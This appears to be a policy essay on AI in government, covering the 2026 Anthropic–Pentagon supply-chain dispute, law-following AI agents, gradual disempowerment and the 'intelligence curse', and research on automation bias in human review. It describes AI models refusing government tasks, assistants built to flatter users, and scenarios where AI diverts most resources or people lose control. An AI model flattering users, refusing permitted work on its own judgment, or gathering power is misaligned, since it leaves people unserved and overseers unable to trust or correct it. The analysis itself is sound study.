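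Even strict enforcement of the law could depart from what legislators wanted. Suppose Congress sets a fine of $1,000 for an offence and inspectors catch one offender in 50, so offending costs $20 on average. If AI catches everybody, the average rises to $1,000, although Congress never raised the fine. Rozenshtein concedes that automated enforcement could be more consistent and accurate than human enforcement, but he argues that legislators set harsh penalties assuming officials would overlook minor cases.

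### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon used the democratic argument against one of its suppliers, Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could pick a target and attack it without a person being involved. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

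On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March.

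Human officials did little to slow any of this down. Eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered an end to the use of Claude, most of them within hours of the president's post. The court later held those orders unlawful. The Pentagon's own rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk first. Instead, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. People can evidently change course almost as fast as Schneier and Sanders expect machines to, at least when the order is as simple as to stop using a product.

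Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
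| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the difference in the first row comes from the two laws. The appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's reasons didn't matter. The disagreement over motive is harder to attribute to the laws. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the talks broke down. Judge Lin gave more weight to the government's words, which included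 complaints about Anthropic's "hostile" behaviour in the press.

The courts also differed about what Anthropic could do to the military. Judge Lin found that the limits existed only on paper, since the company couldn't see what the military asked Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The appeals court was more concerned that Anthropic could train whatever limits it liked into the next model. Claude had refused some government tasks before, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

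The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). According to National Law Review, even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could qualify as a risk under the majority's reasoning.

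For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

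Whatever the courts decide, a single supplier's limits are a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department was collapsing. Like Nixon, Hegseth could go to the next in line. Anthropic also lacked the knowledge that makes civil servants a useful check. It couldn't see how the military was using Claude, so it couldn't refuse or expose a particular order.

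One can fairly object to giving a company even this much influence. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates operational uncertainty. Voters also can't dismiss Anthropic's board. The company replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On that account, its limits amounted to refusing to sell for two purposes. Michael, however, said Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, which would have been much closer to a veto.

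### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some lawyers would prefer the law to require the limits in government AI, so that the limits don't depend on a company's values. A "law-following" agent would carry out lawful instructions, including ones its designers disliked, and refuse unlawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such agents could also obey court orders automatically and report abuses to Congress. If this worked, copying would help to restrain a leader, because every copy would refuse an unlawful order and a president could not find a willing one by working down the hierarchy.

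Somebody would have to tell the agent what the law is. In the US executive branch, the Office of Legal Counsel normally does this. It is part of the Justice Department, and other agencies treat its opinions as binding. In 2002 it defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could use brutal interrogation methods, and it withdrew the opinion two years later. An agent that followed the office's opinions would have helped with the interrogations in the meantime. Waiting for a court would not have solved the problem, because courts rarely rule on a secret programme before it begins. If the agent relied on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it would gain power that nobody voted to give it.

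The people these limits are supposed to restrain might also be able to remove them. Anyone who has a copy of a model can retrain it, and a small amount of retraining can remove its refusals. Congress could require agencies to get its approval before using or altering an AI agent for sensitive work, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues list for further study. But the president could veto such a law, or keep the system secret and interpret the requirement narrowly, as Rozenshtein points out. Enemies could exploit rigid limits too, for example by putting rocket launchers next to a hospital if a military system would never fire near one.

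The Anthropic case shows how hard it would be for an AI official to apply disputed law. Suppose an AI agent in the Pentagon had received the order to remove Claude in March. A court in California later found the designation unlawful under one statute, while a court in Washington upheld it under another by two votes to one. Frazier (2026) criticises the Washington majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning. The agent could not have known which view would prevail. If it refused every order of doubtful legality, it would block many that courts would uphold, but if it obeyed whenever there was a respectable argument for doing so, it would rarely refuse, because the president's lawyers could nearly always supply one.

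A rule from military law would be a workable compromise. American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is clearly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI agent that followed this rule would refuse to kill villagers or defy a court order that named its agency, and it would leave arguable cases to the courts. This would prevent some of the worst abuses, but not the conduct covered by the interrogation opinion, which lawyers wrote to make that conduct look arguable.

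A company that built such refusals into its models without being told to would take a legal risk. The D.C. Circuit reads "manipulates" to cover a supplier training its product not to perform tasks, however good its reasons, and a model that refuses to break the law is refusing to perform a task. The company could answer that the government has no legitimate use for a system that breaks the law, but it might have to make that argument after losing its contracts. Unless Congress requires the refusals or the full court narrows the ruling, selling obedient agents to the government is the safer commercial choice.

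## Would governments still serve people whose work they did not need?

Governments could still serve people whose work they did not need, but they would have lost one of their strongest reasons to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because they have always needed them to function. Replacing human officials with obedient AI would be only one of the changes that ended this dependence.

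### The argument for gradual disempowerment

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions serving them in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. A government that wants engineers has to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to give the population political rights. Most people also pay taxes and obey the law voluntarily, and a state would struggle if they stopped.

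Even dictators depend on people. A secret police force needs recruits, who have friends and relatives among the people they watch. If a ruler harms those people too badly, the security forces may overthrow him or stand aside while someone else does. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

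AI could end governments' dependence on their people. If AI did most of the work, a government would get most of its revenue from the profits AI generates, and it could run its offices, police and army with far fewer people. It would then gain much less from having an educated or contented population. Strikes and boycotts would also lose force, because a strike hurts an employer only if it needs the strikers, and a boycott hurts a company only if its customers have money to spend. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and people who lost that income would lose much of their influence as consumers. They could still vote, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and explain them, and AI surveillance might stop protests before they grew.

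Competition would make it hard to hold back from replacing people with AI. A firm whose managers checked every decision could lose business to one that let AI decide, and a country that kept people in charge of its army could fall behind a rival that didn't. Workers would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI still more attractive to employers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI and taxes on its profits mostly as stopgaps. If only some countries adopted these measures, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least influence.

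No one knows how strong this pressure will be. The shop and café that Andon Labs handed to AI agents lost money, so no competitor has had to copy them yet. The argument applies only once automated institutions work better than human ones.

Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that favoured it. AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. Harmful ideologies used to depend on human followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even if it ruined the people who believed it.

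A government could solve the immediate problem of poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but this could leave people with even less power over the state. People who used to fund the government, and had economic leverage over it as a result, would now depend on it for food and rent, which would give it leverage over them.

None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing their influence. They also think people might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably, and that in the worst case humanity could die out.

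*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while a few essential tasks still needed people, those people could have more bargaining power than workers do today. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour would then eventually receive all the income.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about money and power. They say that states and large companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in revenue and because they can threaten those in charge, by voting them out or by revolting. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason, and they call the result the intelligence curse.

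Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, and the child grows up to pay $400,000 more in tax than someone without schooling. The government comes out $250,000 ahead. If AI does the work and the adult never earns a wage, the government spends the same $150,000 and gets no extra tax back. It might still pay for schooling because voters want it, or because ministers believe children should learn.

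The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up worse governed than others. Many of these countries are rentier states, which live on income from a resource rather than on taxes from their people. Drago and Laine think AI will resemble oil more than it resembles earlier machines, because it takes enormous capital to develop and will be controlled by a few companies and states, who will be able to earn money from it without employing many people.

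Tax figures could show whether the curse was setting in. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grew to provide shares as large as oil does in those two countries, governments would depend much less on their workers.

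Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their people for other work, whereas AI would keep improving. Oil states also still need people to fight and govern, and AI could eventually do both.

### What oil has done to governments

Oil states have existed long enough for researchers to test the analogy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the research and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. From 1960 to 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as countries with it.

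The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They argued that oil countries differ from others in ways that earlier studies had not accounted for and that could explain why so many are dictatorships. When they followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, they found no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, ran the same data again and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found a marked curse after the late 1970s, but no strong evidence of one before then. For most of the two centuries that Haber and Menaldo studied, few countries produced much oil. There were four significant producers in 1949 and 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry and kept the money.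 Since 1980, countries without oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of producers whose oil is worth at least $500 per person a year.

Lall used a statistical method to fill gaps in the data and found support for this account. The effect also seems to work in reverse. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* found that, 15 years after oil production peaked, countries' democracy scores were about nine percentage points above their previous trend. This increase occurred mainly in countries where the peak came after 1980.

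Other researchers remain unconvinced. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point to large differences between regions and substantial evidence against a political curse. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier. Regional history makes the oil evidence hard to interpret, because many of the new democracies after 1980 were in Eastern Europe and Latin America and had other reasons to change. The oil evidence is not proof, but it does make the analogy worth taking seriously.

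The intelligence curse argument also depends on why oil has this effect. Drago and Laine's explanation is that governments can ignore people whose taxes they don't need, and that people who pay no tax demand less. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, who monitored officials more closely when the researchers made taxation part of the exercise, but not when the money was a windfall. Surveys in 15 African countries found that where resource income rose, people reported weaker tax enforcement and wanted democracy less. Comparisons between whole countries support the explanation less firmly. Oil money may also keep dictators in power by paying for repression and loyal armies.

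Oil began to protect dictators once nationalisation gave the profits to governments instead of companies. A study of five former Soviet states likewise found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Heavy taxes on AI are the usual proposal for protecting people who lose their wages, but they would also make governments more like the oil states of the 1980s. If AI companies kept their profits instead, governments would need other taxpayers for longer, but the companies' owners would become extremely powerful.

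A government's reliance on a resource does not determine how it treats people. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to. In support, it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think autocrats share oil money when they have reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could leave rulers with much less to fear.

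### Oil democracies and pensioners

Oil has had less effect on established democracies than on dictatorships. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such benefit, and a few find that it harms only democracies that are poor or have weak institutions. Windfalls seem to help elected local politicians stay in office. In Brazil, they also lowered the average education of candidates for mayor. A democracy with plenty of AI revenue might therefore keep its elections but become less well governed.

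Norway is the best-known example of a country that stayed well governed after finding oil. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. But about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, and Norway needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers as much as any other country does. Its experience shows that good government can survive a large oil income, but not whether it would survive if the state no longer needed its people.

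The Gulf monarchies are a closer parallel in one way. In the United Arab Emirates, the foreign majority does most of the work, yet citizens have far more generous benefits and a much more secure right to stay. Citizenship evidently protects people there more than being needed for work does, although it has not given Emiratis the power to remove their rulers.

Pensioners in rich democracies have political power. They vote at higher rates than the young, and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. Britain normally raises its state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. A government that cared only about future tax revenue would spend the money on children instead.

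But pensioners have allies that a whole population without work would lack. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and a government that depends on workers has to consider their wishes. If nobody worked, people would have to rely on the vote alone. That would be enough as long as governments that lost elections left office, which depends on whether officials and soldiers, or the AI systems that replaced them, would refuse to keep a defeated leader in power.

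### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, the money they make goes to their owners, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between ever more copies could push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. So the likely danger is that a small number of people become enormously rich.

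Davidson makes the same argument about the state. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people control them. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people intended, these leaders could ask for an honest warning if they were about to lose control. They would have strong reason to prevent that, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

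Davidson also doesn't think that people always lose when they hand decisions to AI. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want. Someone who hires a good lawyer makes fewer legal decisions herself and is usually better off. But she can dismiss the lawyer, and a population that had handed its government over to AI would need a similar power.

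Davidson also tried to make the most convincing case for the opposite view. In that scenario, AI systems serve people's interests only partly, though they don't seek power, and companies sell assistants that flatter their users because honest ones are less popular. People who want to keep up with their rivals have to use AI that uses over 99% of what it produces for its own ends. Some see what is happening, but others deny it or decide that the AI systems deserve the resources. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still much less likely than a deliberate seizure of power.

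### Kulveit's reply

In the discussion that followed *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that people could lose their influence even if AI did what its developers wanted and resolved conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. Ownership protects people only while a state enforces property rights, and taxes on AI help them only while a state chooses to share the proceeds. Both remedies therefore depend on the state, whose incentives would change once it no longer needed people's work.

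Davidson asked why this would be worse than today, when property already depends entirely on the state. The best answer is that people who can work can still earn a living if they lose their property. A worker on $40,000 a year who loses $50,000 in savings is in trouble but can still buy food. Someone who lives on dividends and loses the shares has nothing to live on, and can't pressure the government by refusing to work.

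Investors could also fall behind without anyone taking their property. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost ground to industrial entrepreneurs. When Davidson wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But Davidson pointed out that such restrictions would mainly benefit the people allowed to invest, not AI systems.

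Kulveit also doubts that people who formally hold power would keep it in practice. British governments do a great deal in the name of the King, who decides almost none of it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution more than the person at its head, so officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems obeyed the president personally instead, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

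Another participant objected that the history of the English monarchy resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual loss of influence. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind.

Davidson has the stronger case on whether everyone would lose power. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that would weaken ordinary people, but they do not explain convincingly why the few who controlled aligned AI would let themselves be ruined too. Their case is much stronger if AI is only partly aligned, or if rivals can't trust each other enough to slow down.

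Kulveit is more persuasive about what would protect everyone else. Most people own too little to live on, so they would depend on tax revenue and on a government willing to distribute it. Davidson largely agrees that the government might have little reason to do so. For someone with no shares and no influence, it would hardly matter whether a few people or a set of AI systems had taken control.

Davidson suggests making people less dependent on yearly payments by using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital. The government would require people to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Norway's fund holds about $300,000 per person, which would yield $9,000 a year at a 3% return after inflation. That is not enough to live on in Norway. Returns might be much higher if AI made the economy grow quickly, but a later government could still change the law or take the money.

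That is a reason to act early. People will have less bargaining power once the problem begins, though they will also understand it better and have AI to help them solve it, which is why Davidson thinks a gradual problem can wait. Norway had working courts, elections and a competent civil service before the oil money arrived. A country that waited until the AI money arrived would have to build its protections against the wishes of whoever was already receiving it.

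### What voters learn at work

Even a government that still depends on votes will serve people badly if voters can't tell good policies from bad ones. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) presents a model in which people learn to judge policy partly through their jobs, so AI could change how well they vote without putting anyone out of work.

Consider a port. A customs specialist knows how inspections work, and a terminal operator knows how to unload ships. A coordinator knows less about each but understands how a delay in one affects the other. In the model, every worker has the same total amount of knowledge and divides it among fields. A voter's understanding of a policy is

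b = min(sₖ/uₖ) / ℓ

where sₖ is the share of the voter's knowledge in field k, uₖ is the share of the necessary knowledge that comes from that field, and ℓ is the difficulty of combining that many fields. The minimum means that a voter's weakest necessary field limits their understanding, however much they know about the others.

Suppose a plan to expand the port draws equally on customs, terminals and transport, and ℓ is 2 for three fields. A customs specialist who knows nothing about the other two scores 0. A coordinator whose knowledge is divided equally among the three scores ½. But the specialist is the better judge of a rule that concerns only customs, scoring 1 to the coordinator's ⅓.

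Candidates in the model put more effort into their policies when voters are better at judging those policies. At the election, each candidate's effort e satisfies e × c′(e) = B/4, where B is the voters' average understanding and c′(e) is the marginal cost of effort.

In one of Bonomi's examples, with three equally important fields, the most efficient organisation employs 48% of workers as specialists in one field, 36% in jobs that combine two, and 16% as coordinators who know all three. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the work, measured by labour saved, and everyone it displaces finds another job in the same organisation.

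| | Before AI | AI takes over specialist work | AI takes over coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in one field | 48% | 42% | 53% |
| Workers who combine two fields | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| Coordinators who know all three | 16% | 18% | 7% |
| Output | 100 | 111 | 111 |

Output rises equally whether AI replaces specialists or coordinators, but only the coordinators can judge the port expansion. If every policy were like the port expansion, and the burden on candidates rose with the square of their effort, they would put in about 5% more effort when AI replaced specialists and about 35% less when it replaced coordinators.

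Firms would have no reason to consider this, because no single firm's choice noticeably affects an election. They put AI wherever it saves the most labour, so if it saves even slightly more in coordination than in specialist work, they will use it in coordination first. Bonomi proves that when this advantage is small enough, society would have been better off if AI had taken the specialist work. The result does not extend to large advantages, since the extra output might then be worth more than the lost understanding.

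So far, firms have done some of each. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the code while people still steer the changes, so people keep the broader work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe head offices that would use AI to coordinate more branches than their staff could track, which would leave people with the narrower work.

Giving better-informed people more votes would not necessarily solve the problem. Where politicians can direct spending to particular groups, well-informed voters already get more of it, and extra votes would get them even more. These voters may also keep what they know to themselves, because other people, if better informed, would compete for the same money. Bonomi sees more promise in education that goes beyond what a job requires.

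The evidence for the model is descriptive. In a Dutch survey, people answered questions about family policy slightly more accurately when the subject was closer to their occupation. Each standard deviation of closeness was associated with 1.63 percentage points more correct answers, against an average of 49%. In a European Central Bank survey, people with coordinating duties answered questions about inflation and the bank's role more accurately. The survey covered two such duties, supervising a team and contributing to strategy, and each was associated with a gain of 2.57 points. When the same person's duties changed from year to year, the difference was 1.30 points.

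These differences are small, and Bonomi says they do not show that the jobs caused them. The surveys did not measure whether better-informed voters get better policies, or whether AI changes what workers know. In the model, every displaced worker moves to another job, so it does not cover people who stop working. They would no longer learn about policy from a job but would have more time to learn about it in other ways, including from AI.

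## Does a human reviewer keep an automated decision accountable?

A human reviewer keeps an automated decision accountable only if she has time to form her own view of the case and can overrule the machine without being penalised. Reviewers often lack the time, the freedom to overrule, or both. Experiments have also found that when the machine is more accurate than the person, letting the person change its answers tends to make the results worse.

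### What a reviewer is for

Organisations expect a human reviewer to catch the machine's errors, consider information it doesn't have, and answer for the decision. Each task requires different conditions, as the refusal of a housing benefit claim illustrates.

| Purpose | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | To compare the result with the documents | The payslips themselves, not only a summary | To decide the claim unaided | To reject the result without penalty |
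| Weigh what the system can't see | To speak to the claimant | Facts that are not in the file | To judge people and exceptional cases | To depart from the usual outcome |
| Answer for the decision | To form reasons of her own | How the system reached its result and how often it is wrong | To explain the refusal to a tribunal | To stop using the system if it is faulty |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a problem of how an organisation is designed, and second as a problem of what the reviewer sees on screen. A better screen can give a caseworker more information, but not more time or authority.

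Lawmakers have mostly taken these conditions for granted. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required officials to keep the discretion to overrule the software, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt software they should not be using. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as still the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, from the White House's framework to state bills.

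### Seventy-two seconds a case

A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and those who could consult a language model took a median of 519 seconds per case. At that pace, 400 cases would take more than seven working days. A benefit claim may be simpler than a diagnosis, but hardly anyone could check several months of payslips in 72 seconds.

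Careful work on some cases leaves less time for the rest. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 30 doubtful cases, she has 29 seconds for each of the other 370. If she must also spend 15 minutes writing a justification whenever she overrules the system, each disagreement puts her about twelve cases behind, while agreeing takes no extra time.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses this problem in the case of Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. A public register states that the caseworker always has the final say. One study participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time and may have to defend each departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality assurance staff check.

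The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took even a little extra effort, or when they thought well of AI.

### Do reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, and it affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.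 However, the researchers invented the suggestions, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors; for the other, they did not. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

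Warnings about an AI's reliability can help human reviewers. In a trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a display that showed ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation. Half of the six cases contained planted errors. Doctors who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other AI models, so an error that all the models shared could still get a green rating.

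Some studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found it and four that did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job than when online workers judged something they had no stake in. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the general public both switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one in fewer than 10% of cases. In a trial at real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial could not test whether the doctors would have caught one.

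*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that judges frequently overrule the software. In one experiment, they followed its recommendations only 70% of the time. But only some judges did better than the algorithm. In one study of sentencing, departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

How often reviewers overrule a system is a poor measure of oversight, although *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses it to judge whether human review of welfare software is nominal. Suppose a system gets 20 of 400 cases wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 20. A reviewer who rejected 20 at random would have the same rejection rate, but would on average catch one error and overturn 19 correct decisions. A rate near zero is a reasonable warning sign, but an agency would learn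 much more by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers found.

### Do people still improve the results?

Whether reviewers help depends heavily on whether they are better at the task than the machine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

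The average combines opposite results. The combination beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the better of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person advised by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

In 400 cases, the AI alone would make 108 mistakes on either task. Adding a person would raise that to 124 for the hotel reviews and cut it to 40 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves instead of the machine.

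Generative AI has not changed the general pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse newer experiments, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. People with AI did better where each handled different parts of the work. That finding was exploratory, and the human checks on the agents' work were small.

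People can add very little to a strong model's accuracy if nobody knows when to use their answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited over 420 people online to answer questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, while the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so picking the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Choosing between them by confidence raised it only to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

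Xu and colleagues then gave people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI has a drawback too, because the second AI might repeat mistakes that a person could catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of people with models on questions about AI safety. People's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two different models' errors were with each other (0.60). The people got 62.5% right and one model got 65.3%, but picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78%. The researchers found no method that captured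 much of this potential gain.

These experiments used cases with known correct answers, and many used online volunteers instead of trained officials. They are good evidence about catching errors in a fixed file, but much weaker evidence about a caseworker who can phone the claimant and learn something the file doesn't contain.

### A near miss with a care assessment

Some of the most useful checks depend on such knowledge. Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work with AI in British public services or make policy on it (*Fault Lines*, 2026). One interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment of someone's care needs. The summary "called out something completely different". The social worker noticed because she read it, and the interviewee said that otherwise the person might not have received the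 right care plan.

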